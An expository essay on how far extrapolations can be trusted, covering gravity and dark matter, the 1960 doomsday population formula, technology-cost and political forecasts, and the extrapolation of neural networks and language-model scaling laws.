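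MOND predicts the rotation of many galaxies well from their visible matter alone. But under MOND, galaxy clusters still seem to contain about twice the mass that astronomers can see, and only elaborate relativistic versions of the theory can match the cosmic microwave background. Dark matter explains both more naturally, but underground detectors had found no confirmed dark-matter particle by the end of 2025, despite decades of increasingly sensitive searches.

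Pairs of widely separated stars offer a direct test of gravity at low accelerations, because they should contain very little dark matter. In 2023 Kyu-Hyun Chae reported that gravity between such stars was about 40 per cent stronger than Newton's law predicts. Indranil Banik and colleagues also used data from the Gaia satellite but found that Newton's law fitted much better than MOND. They disagree largely about how to select the pairs and allow for undetected third stars, and the argument was still going on in 2025.

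Dark energy has become less certain too. In March 2025 the Arizona survey reported signs that it has weakened over time instead of staying constant. The evidence ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova data the team included. That is suggestive but short of the usual standard for a discovery in physics.

On present evidence, general relativity probably holds across an extrapolation of fifteen powers of ten. Most cosmologists accept dark matter, but the dispute with MOND remains open in 2026. Confirming a dark matter particle would largely settle it. Until then, general relativity's success at cosmic scales depends on matter that physicists know of only through the theory itself.

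### How far to trust a collection of cases

We should not use these examples to estimate how often extrapolations fail. Historians remember Kelvin's mistake because he was eminent and confident, but they rarely write about the many engineers who extrapolated slightly beyond a table's range and built sound bridges. Some errors are also missing from the record, because the people who made them noticed in time and never published.

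Successes are also easy to overlook, because they stop being extrapolations once someone makes the measurement. The fourth-power law at 5,500 °C, for example, is now an ordinary laboratory tool. We also choose how to measure a gap after we know the outcome. Langley's gap looks short if we count doublings of wavelength, but someone who already knew about the absorption at 60 microns might have measured the gap by the size of the missing term, which more than triples between 5.3 and 10 microns.

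Clerke partly avoids the first problem because she lists attempts to answer a single question, including forgotten ones. She names thirteen people or teams who estimated the temperature of the Sun's surface. For five of them, the last figure she gives is within a factor of two of the modern value. All five figures date from 1879, the year Stefan published his law, or later, although three were obtained without it. Henry Le Chatelier, for instance, got 7,600 °C from a formula that Clerke called "intricate and unaccountable".

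But thirteen attempts on one star, several of which shared data, are far too few to show how failure depends on distance.

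## How forecasts have fared as their horizon lengthens

Forecasts provide larger samples than the history of physics, and each has a date on which people can check it. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois calculated in *Science* that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a famous date that has just passed.

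### The population forecast for November 2026

Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills up. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people might do the opposite, because they cooperate, and a larger population may be better at overcoming dangers. They assumed that the growth rate rises with some power of the population N:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where t is the year and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. They fitted the constants to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, which gave

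N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

On this curve, each doubling takes about half the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings occur before the end of 2026. An exponential curve, by contrast, doubles at regular intervals and never reaches infinity.

The fitted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so naming the day was at least partly a joke. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) notes that the day was von Foerster's birthday. The historian Alan MacEachern writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician.

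The table compares the formula with the United Nations' 2024 estimates, in billions. The last column is a baseline that applies the 1950s growth rate (about 21 per cent) to every later decade.

| Year | 1960 formula | UN estimate | 1950s growth repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 9.4 |

The formula for world population was within about 12 per cent in both 1980 and 2000, much better than its critics expected. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". But in 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a paper called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms finds in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population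 was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday.

The baseline did better at all three dates, which makes this record less impressive. Most of the people who will be alive in twenty years are alive already, so many different rules would have come fairly close. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus, says the formula outperformed conventional projections, which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s. That isn't true of every projection, since the UN's 1958 medium projection gave about 6.3 billion for 2000.

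The growth rate showed the failure much earlier than the population did. The formula gives a growth rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), or 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 2.1 per cent in 1980, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. The actual rate passed 2 per cent in the 1960s, then fell to about 1.8 per cent by 1980 and 1 per cent by 2020, because families became smaller. Women had about five children each in the early 1960s and about 2.3 in 2020. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science, for *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". When Umpleby published his paper, the population was still above the formula's prediction, but it was growing by about 1.8 per cent a year and the formula required 2.5.

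Von Foerster and his co-authors thought they were barely extrapolating. They wrote that their evidence had to stretch only 4 per cent beyond the last observation, and that they could therefore predict doomsday to within about ten years. The 4 per cent is correct if the distance is measured in years, since 68 years is small compared with 1,958. The rule T/(T + t) would give the curve a 97 per cent chance of lasting that long. But the theory concerned the effect of population on growth, so population is a better scale. On the fitted curve, the population doubled nearly five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and it had to double more than three more times to reach the figure for 2020. Their own graph used a logarithmic scale of the time remaining, on which doomsday is infinitely far from the data.

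As a rough test, they also reported that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This shows that the fit became steadier as data accumulated, but all those data came from before fertility fell.

For any positive value of k the curve becomes infinite at some date, so the data determined only the date, not whether there would be one. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Scientists Got the Date of the End of the World Wrong* (2026, in Arabic) summarises an essay published that week, in which the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse draws the general lesson that how people build a model determines in advance what results it can give. Demographers had objected from the start that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. They were right, but the formula's doubling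 time does not fall below nine months until about May 2025, and its population figure was already more than 50 per cent too high by 2010.

It is also debatable whether the authors were forecasting or warning. They urged people to halve the birth rate, which has since fallen by slightly more than half. When people heed a warning, it can later look like a failed forecast. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that researchers who met in Vienna to mark the date discussed whether such predictions help prevent disasters. There is little reason to credit this prediction with the fall in fertility, which owed a great deal to schooling, contraception and lower child mortality.

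### Thousands of forecasts of technology costs

To measure how error grows with the horizon, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made 6,391 forecasts in a *backtest*. They hid the later part of the data, predicted it from the rest and compared the predictions with what had happened. The data covered 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each one, they took six consecutive years of costs, calculated the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost, and extended that trend by up to 20 years. They then moved the six-year window forward a year and repeated the process.

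They assumed that costs change by a steady percentage each year plus a random shock, and that shocks accumulate, so an unexpectedly expensive year raises the starting point for all later ones. Let K be the typical size of a yearly shock, estimated from the same years as the trend. If the forecaster uses m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected value of (error/K)² is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

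The first fraction accounts for having to estimate K. In the brackets, τ accounts for future shocks and τ²/m for the error in the estimated trend, which carries into every year of the forecast. These two terms are equal when τ = m. Once the horizon is longer than the record, the trend error adds more error to the forecast than future shocks do, which is a good reason to measure a forecast's length against the record behind it.

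With five yearly changes, the typical error is about 1.5K after one year, 4.5K after five and 14K after 20. With sixteen yearly changes, the typical error after 20 years is only about 7K.

In the backtest, errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, and shrank as expected when Farmer and Lafond used longer records. But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They explained this by assuming that part of each shock carries over into the next year, and chose the size of this effect to match the errors. The backtest is therefore better evidence for how fast errors grow than for how large they are.

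Farmer and Lafond applied the corrected formula to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year to $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly price changes, it gives a median forecast for 2030 of about 15 cents per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95 per cent range from about 2 cents to a little over a dollar. They estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. By 2024 Chinese factories were selling panels for about 10 cents a watt, well below the median forecast for that year but within the range. If only six years of prices had been available, the typical error after 20 years would have been a factor of about 20. The trend itself predicts a fall by a factor of only about 7 over that time, so a forecaster could hardly have been sure that prices would fall at all.

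The method doesn't try to predict when a trend will break, but its errors include any breaks in the historical data. Farmer and Lafond conclude that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless. However, they began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole record. One was nuclear electricity. Its cost had risen, and for several decades expert forecasts of that cost were too low by a factor of about three. Nobody forecasting at the time could have known which technologies to leave out. Farmer and Lafond say that their basic results don't depend on which data they include, but the backtest still mainly tests trends that lasted. In the few forecasts beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

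Béla Nagy and colleagues had earlier used nearly the same data to test whether a formula based on a cause forecasts costs better than one based on the date. In Wright's law, costs fall as total past production rises, which suggests that manufacturers learn from experience. In the generalised form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was "not far behind", according to their abstract, which *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes. The comparison cannot settle much about causes, because production usually grew exponentially, so the two laws made almost the same predictions.

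In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) scored published forecasts by whether and when the predicted event happened. Of the nine characteristics they examined, only forecasting method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, and forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, but experts' forecasts were more likely to come true eventually.

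Some fields are much easier to forecast than others over the same period. In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, but that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right. Forecasters could extend a steady trend in computing, while in other fields they often had to guess which inventions would work.

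### Political forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, studied forecasts of two things that seldom change, which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. That choice improved the odds in a subject that seems unpromising for long forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists had estimated the chance of a change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues scored all the forecasts, which guards against singling out a brilliant or foolish one.

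When change is rare, someone who always predicts no change is nearly always right, so the percentage of correct forecasts is a poor measure. A better one is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the change happened than to a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing or giving every case the same probability scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

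*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, an article about the results, reports that specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons. The highest scores on borders were 0.86, at 5 years, so the 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons were more accurate than the 5-year forecasts about borders. The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons grew with the horizon, but they had none on borders, where accuracy fell faster.

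A likely reason is that building a bomb takes many years and leaves traces. In 1988 specialists knew which governments had reactors, enrichment plants and dangerous neighbours. The exact year of a first test is hard to predict, but it matters less in a 25-year forecast. Borders often change when a state collapses, which can happen suddenly. The Soviet Union, for example, collapsed three years after the first set of forecasts.

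These scores look better than they are. Only three new countries have announced themselves as nuclear powers by testing weapons since 1988 (India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006), so a single surprise could have lowered the result considerably. The AUC also measures only how forecasters ranked the countries, not how accurate their probabilities were. A forecaster who gave 90 per cent to every country that got the bomb and 80 per cent to every country that didn't would score a perfect 1 despite greatly exaggerating the danger. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* suggests that the questions were fairly easy and the forecasters unusually good. Still, the results show that a forecast can beat chance over 25 years if the subject changes slowly and the forecaster knows what drives it.

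### Crossing the Atlantic

Trends in technology can also last a long time and then stop. In *Ruthless extrapolation* (Resilience, 2012), the physicist Tom Murphy writes that ships crossing the Atlantic got faster by about 1.2 per cent a year for a few hundred years. If this trend had continued to 2012, a ship would have crossed in 37 hours, which no passenger ship can do.

The trend held up well while shipping companies competed for passengers who wanted a fast crossing. It gives about 76 hours for 1952, when the liner *United States* set a record of just under 83. Jet airliners began crossing in 1958 and soon took most of the traffic, which removed the main reason to build faster liners. Someone in 1900 who extended the trend to 1960 would have expected the fastest crossing to take nearly 70 hours, but by then passengers could fly across in about eight.

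The trend for aircraft was steeper. Crossings got faster by 5.7 per cent a year until Concorde made the trip in a little over three hours. Murphy extends that trend and gets crossing times of 19 minutes for 2012 and 2 minutes for 2050. But Concorde was too expensive to run. It last flew in 2003, and the crossing takes about seven hours again.

Anyone could have seen in 1970 that this trend had to end, because crossing in 2 minutes requires a speed of about 170,000 kilometres an hour, four times what a spacecraft needs to escape the Earth's gravity. But fuel bills and ticket prices stopped the trend at little more than 1 per cent of that speed. Population growth also slowed far short of the demographers' nine-month limit on doubling. A physical limit can rule out an extreme extrapolation, but the trend may end long before reaching that limit.

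The aeroplane was a different kind of surprise from the end of Concorde. No record of ships' crossing times, however long or precise, contained any information about when engineers would invent the aeroplane. Costs, populations and nuclear programmes usually change by a limited amount each year, so forecasters have time to notice an error before it becomes large. But when an outcome depends on a new mechanism, a forecast can be wrong by a factor of eight within a few years of looking accurate.

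### Why long forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from the record. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Others are precise but hard to check, sometimes because nobody still measures the quantity in the same way. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so we often can't distinguish a confident prediction from a tentative one. They also had little incentive to be accurate. Muehlhauser also notes that there is usually no baseline to compare the forecasts with. Without one, the population formula would seem impressive for coming within 12 per cent after 40 years, even though a simpler rule came within 5 per cent.

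Open Philanthropy, the funder that published his review, commissioned a follow-up study of long-range forecasts. The study's results were hard to interpret for some of the same reasons.

Selection is also a problem here, as it was with the cases from physics. The forecast for 13 November 2026 is famous because it was so extreme, and technologies that failed early leave records too short to test. Even Farmer and Lafond's large collection has little evidence at long horizons. Testing a 20-year forecast takes at least 26 years of data, and only 9 of their 53 technologies have that many. By my count from the lengths of their records, those nine provide 121 forecasts at 20 years, 54 of them for the cost of milk in the United States.

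## Experiments on extrapolation in machine learning

Machine learning researchers can choose the tested range, predict a case far outside it, and often check the prediction within days, whereas demographers had to wait 66 years to see how von Foerster's curve would end.

### What a single network does outside its data

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them in small steps until the outputs match a set of examples. In one common design, known as ReLU, each unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The graph of such a network consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks, so beyond the last kink it continues in a straight line.

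Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that a network's output usually straightens almost at once outside the training range. They proved, for an idealised two-layer network of unlimited width, that the output approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin, and that the remaining error in its slope shrinks in inverse proportion to distance. They also trained ordinary networks on inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 or between −1 and 1, and followed the outputs to about ten times that range beyond the edge. They measured straightness by R², which is 1 for a perfect line. More than 96 per cent of the values were above 0.99, whereas the curve x² would score about 0.95 over the same distance.

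The networks therefore failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots when Xu and colleagues tested them on inputs up to 2, 5 and 10. Suppose a network matches x² perfectly between −1 and 1, then continues past 1 in a straight line with the slope it has reached there. It gives 3 instead of 4 at x = 2 (25 per cent too low), 9 instead of 25 at x = 5 (64 per cent too low), and 19 instead of 100 at x = 10 (81 per cent too low).

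When the true rule was a straight line, the networks could extend it from 5 or 10 out to 20 or 50, provided the training examples varied in every direction. They often failed if one input was constant during training or if some inputs were always positive. This is a case of the hidden extrapolation described earlier.

Supplying the right functional form did more to help networks extrapolate than narrowing the gap between training and test ranges would have. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict the motion of three bodies under gravity. The bodies were always at least 30 metres apart in training and between 1 and 20 metres apart in the test. Gravity is 900 times as strong at 1 metre as at 30. Networks that received only masses, positions and velocities did badly. They did much better when the input for each pair also included one body's mass times the separation vector, divided by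 the cube of the distance. The networks could have calculated this quantity from the other inputs, but supplying it left them a nearly linear rule to learn.

Later work has mostly qualified these results rather than overturned them. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only ReLU, whereas many current networks use smoother units such as GELU. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side and rises on the other, but in the paper's measurements the network's output diverged on both sides, presumably because it contained units facing both ways. Kim's *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) finds that even an idealised ReLU network can extrapolate along a quadratic curve when the new point lies very near the origin. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025) describes networks that multiply signals together and can extend some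 non-linear functions. Xu and colleagues had already found that a two-layer network with squaring units could extend a quadratic from 1 to 5, although a four-layer one could not.

These designs all still require someone to guess the right form. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares data from a sine wave between −π and π with data from a ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it. The two curves differ by at most 0.007 in that range, and networks reach indistinguishable training errors on them. But at 2π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is 11.9. A network that receives sin x and cos x as inputs can continue the wave, but someone has to know that the data repeat. This is a version of Goodman's problem, and the paper proves that it arises for any finite stretch of data.

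Most of these experiments used between 1 and 32 input variables. With thousands of variables, nearly every new case lies outside the convex hull of the training data, yet networks still classify most ordinary test photographs correctly. The results are therefore better evidence about formulas than about photographs. However, *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports poor accuracy even on inputs slightly outside the training data, and worse accuracy farther away.

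### Scaling laws and how researchers fit them

Another kind of experiment extrapolates from small networks to large ones. A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct token probability p, the loss for that token is −log p, and researchers average this over many tokens.

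A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how the loss changes with the size of the model and the amount of training. The most widely used one is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the error from using a limited model, and the third is the error from training it on limited text. E is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict the next word perfectly.

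The cost of training, called *compute*, is about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. For a fixed budget C, we can find the values of N and D that give the lowest loss. They grow as

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, model size and the amount of training text should each grow as the square root of compute.

To fit a law, researchers train many small models, keep the best result at each budget and choose the constants that bring the formula closest to those results. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a simple version, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of loss and compute by least squares. This amounts to assuming that E is zero.

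This assumption can cause small errors within the tested range and large ones outside it. Suppose the true loss is 1.7 + 2x^(−0.15), where x is compute as a multiple of the smallest run, and someone draws a straight line through the losses at x = 1 and x = 100 on a log-log plot. The line is within about 1.5 per cent of the true loss in that range. At ten times the compute of the largest run, the forecast is 4 per cent too low. At a thousand times, it is 18 per cent too low and below 1.7, which no model can reach.

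### Two laws that gave different advice

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made scaling laws famous with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Some of their trends held over more than seven powers of ten. They advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their formulas as N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27, where N is model size, D is the amount of training data and C is compute.

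Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model 5.4 times larger, while Hoffmann's makes it 3.2 times larger. If both rules start from the same model, their recommended sizes differ by a factor of 1.7 at ten times the compute, 4.9 at a thousand times and 24 at a million times.

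Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice beyond the range of their own experiments. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, a little over four times as many as the largest model in their fit, which had 16 billion. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, but was trained on four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher.

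In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the earlier rule's error to three details that matter most in small models. The first was that Kaplan and colleagues left the parameters that convert words into numbers out of their count. In Porian's models, this omits 94 per cent of the smallest network but only 8 per cent of the largest, so the counted size grows about 2,500-fold across the series while the real size grows 174-fold. The other two were the schedule for increasing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the failure to tune such settings separately for each model size.

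Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that how thoroughly the settings are tuned matters far more than how the parameters are counted. They tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable law from each. But when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they found no law. A law became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. They asked whether the loss follows a predictable curve, whereas Porian and colleagues asked how to divide a compute budget, so both findings could be right.

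Poor tuning also tends to bias a forecast. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of hyperparameter combinations came close to the best loss, against 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A hasty search will therefore make the small models look worse than they could be, and loss will appear to fall more steeply with size than it does.

### Predicting the loss of larger models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a much longer extrapolation. OpenAI fitted L = aC^b + c, which relates loss to training compute, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it used the fit to predict the model's final loss on a private collection of computer code, and it reported "high accuracy". *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) estimates from the report's graph that all the runs, including GPT-4,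 span about ten powers of ten in compute. The smaller models therefore covered about six powers of ten, and the prediction extended four beyond them.

The best-documented recent test comes from Marin, an open research project. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a series of models called Delphi and a forecast of the largest run's final loss, which the team registered before that run finished. The models behind the forecast each used at most about 1/300 of that run's compute, and the forecast was within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss.

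A small percentage difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* finds that in nearly all studies that leave out the irreducible term, loss is roughly proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by only 11 per cent. By this rule, someone who had expected no improvement in Delphi after the small runs would have predicted a loss about a third too high. An error of 0.2 per cent is impressive by comparison. It corresponds to misjudging the compute by about 4 per cent, and an error of 3.5 per cent would correspond to misjudging it by a factor of two.

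*Predict before you train* (2026) obtained similar accuracy in another field, with models that analyse particle collisions. It fitted a formula to 136 combinations of compute and model size, then used it to predict the results of five larger models. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) checked a law for language models with a single larger run, whose result fell on the curve. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) used models of only two sizes to predict the results of five larger ones, some of which were trained on the same text up to 64 times.

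Other tests show how much the accuracy of an extrapolation depends on the formula. *Skaling* (2026) held back the 112 runs that used the most compute in a public collection and predicted them from runs that used less. A new formula, in which the effects of model size and text interact, had an average error of 0.60 per cent. Hoffmann's formula, fitted to the same runs and tested on the same 112, had an error 3.9 times as large. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) also found Hoffmann's formula substantially worse than two newer ones on seven runs that used only 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the runs in the fit.

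*InfoLaw* (2026) suggests one reason scaling laws can fail at high compute. Developers prefer high-quality text, but the supply is limited, so large runs have to repeat it. A law that leaves out repetition works for small models but becomes too optimistic at high compute. Repetition is an unrecognised term whose effect is negligible at small scale, like the Earth's curvature across a football field.

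| Test | Tested range | Longest gap | Error in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | about six powers of ten | 10,000 times the compute | "high accuracy" |
| Marin | from 3 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | 300 times the compute | 0.2% |
| *Predict before you train* | up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 113 times the compute | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at most |
| *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs | 8 times the compute | on the fitted curve |
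| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | 14 and 30 million parameters | 20 times the parameters | about 8%, against 5% inside the fit |
| *InfoLaw* | 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters | 6 times the parameters | usual law too optimistic, new law close |

The gaps between model sizes are larger in compute than in parameters. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 20 times the parameters takes 400 times the compute to train.

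### Curves with bends

Most users of a model care about what it can do, which its loss measures only indirectly. On many tasks, scores stay flat for a while, then climb, and sometimes fall again. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that scaling curves often begin flat and only later follow a power law.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposed a formula for such curves. With one bend it is

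y = a + b x^(−c₀) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f),

where x is the scale, d is the position of the bend and f is its smoothness. Well below d, the quantity y − a falls as the power c₀ of the scale, and well above d it falls as the power c₀ + c₁. More bends require more factors. With enough of them the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit proves little, and the paper judges the formula by its predictions of held-out points. It reports that these were quite accurate and that most curves needed only a few bends.

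A smooth bend, like the density maximum of water, shows up earlier than a sharp one, which is more like freezing. Suppose c₁ is 0.5 and the largest run so far is at a tenth of d. If the bend is smooth, with f equal to 1, it has already lowered y − a by nearly 5 per cent, which careful measurements could detect. If it is sharp, with f equal to 0.2, the reduction is one part in a million. In both cases, y − a at ten times d is only about 30 per cent of what the unbent curve would give.

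Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often performance on a task follows a simple curve as the loss improves. They re-examined 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). That paper had found that performance averaged over many tasks was predictable, and had left single tasks to future work. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 per cent). On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, was noisy or improved suddenly.

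The experimental set-up could change the result. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and highlighted three on which the groups got different curves. On a test of common sense, accuracy followed a clean curve in one group's data and rose and fell in the other's. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one group saw no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The figure of 39 per cent measures how many curves have a convenient shape, not how far a forecast for any of the other tasks would miss.

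### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On some tasks, accuracy stayed near chance through a long series of increasingly large models and then rose quickly. If these jumps are real changes in the models, they cannot be predicted from small models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, its chance of solving the problem rises from 0.1 to 3 to 35 per cent (assuming the steps are independent). At 50 per cent per step, the model will probably score zero on a test of 100 problems. A score that gives partial credit, or measures the probability the model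 assigns to the right answer, would show the improvement from the start.

The Delphi models behave as Marin expected on this account. Below about 10²¹ FLOPs, their accuracy stays near chance while the probability they assign to the right answer improves smoothly. The jump in accuracy is more like the curvature of the Earth than like freezing, because the models were already improving and accuracy was too coarse a measure to show it.

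Schaeffer's explanation does not cover every case. According to Lourie, Hu and Cho, later researchers found some tasks that stayed "stubbornly emergent" even when they changed the score. If a finer score also stays flat in small models, the scoring rule is probably not the whole cause, although a still finer score might show some improvement.

Even when a jump comes from the scoring rule, we may still need to predict it, because a partly correct answer doesn't help a user with a ten-step problem. Marin's team had to convert forecast probabilities into forecast accuracy. They could not estimate the relationship between the two from their small models, because none scored above chance, so they used other developers' models. This adds the assumption that Delphi models resemble those models.

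*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, avoids this by making the problems easier. The researchers gave the Delphi models varying amounts of help with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the most successful version, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that scored almost nothing without it. They fitted one formula to both help and compute, then set the help to zero and the compute to that of the largest model.

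This method used runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs to predict the accuracy of the 10²³ FLOP model to within 3 percentage points. The model's actual accuracy was 25.9 per cent. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same runs gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including runs of up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points. Extrapolating a thousandfold in compute with hints was therefore more accurate than extrapolating tenfold without them. Shen and Meinshausen's method benefited from variation in the absorbed dose for much the same reason, since in both cases the data carry some information about what lies beyond the apparent edge of the tested range.

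The researchers also tried a simpler version of hinting, both on Delphi and on four other families of models with harder problems. It beat the ordinary method in 17 of 19 comparisons. In one case, the ordinary method predicted an accuracy near 100 per cent when the actual figure was 12. But van Adrichem and colleagues already had the larger models when they developed their method, so this was a backtest, unlike Marin's forecast. Two other kinds of hint, used alone on Delphi, had large errors at gaps above ten. The result also depended on repeating the small runs. With only the original run at each budget, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

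### Whether error grew with the gap

Within a single method, error usually grew with the gap between the fitted runs and the target. The largest error for the best hinting method, 6.6 points, came when the largest run in the fit had 0.03 per cent of the target's compute. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law several times to separate samples of small runs. The fits agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* forecasts a later stage of training. Its predictions get worse when the reader removes the largest of the small runs, and the fit collapses when the reader removes more.

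These comparisons do not isolate the effect of distance, because removing the largest runs lengthens the gap but also shortens the tested range and leaves fewer points to fit. A cleaner experiment would keep the fit fixed and compare many targets at different distances. *Predict before you train* did this with five models, and all the prediction errors were within 0.66 per cent, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

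When different methods are compared, the length of the gap didn't predict the error well. Marin's forecast had an error of 0.2 per cent over a gap of 300, while in *Practical Scaling Laws* Hoffmann's formula did worse than newer formulas over gaps of less than six. The formula, the tuning and the choice of score all mattered more than the length of the gap. Published forecasts are also probably more accurate than typical ones, since a team whose forecast fails has less reason to write it up. Registration partly protects Marin's forecast from this bias, but most of the others lack such protection.

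Some questions about large models stay open however carefully researchers test small ones. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for the layers that keep a network's internal numbers in a steady range, before or after each main block. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Placing the layers before each block worked better at every size they trained. The fitted curves will cross at some larger size, where the other design becomes better, if each design has its own irreducible loss, but they will never cross if the two share the same one. Researchers cannot tell from the small runs which is true, because the irreducible loss becomes measurable only when the curve starts to flatten.

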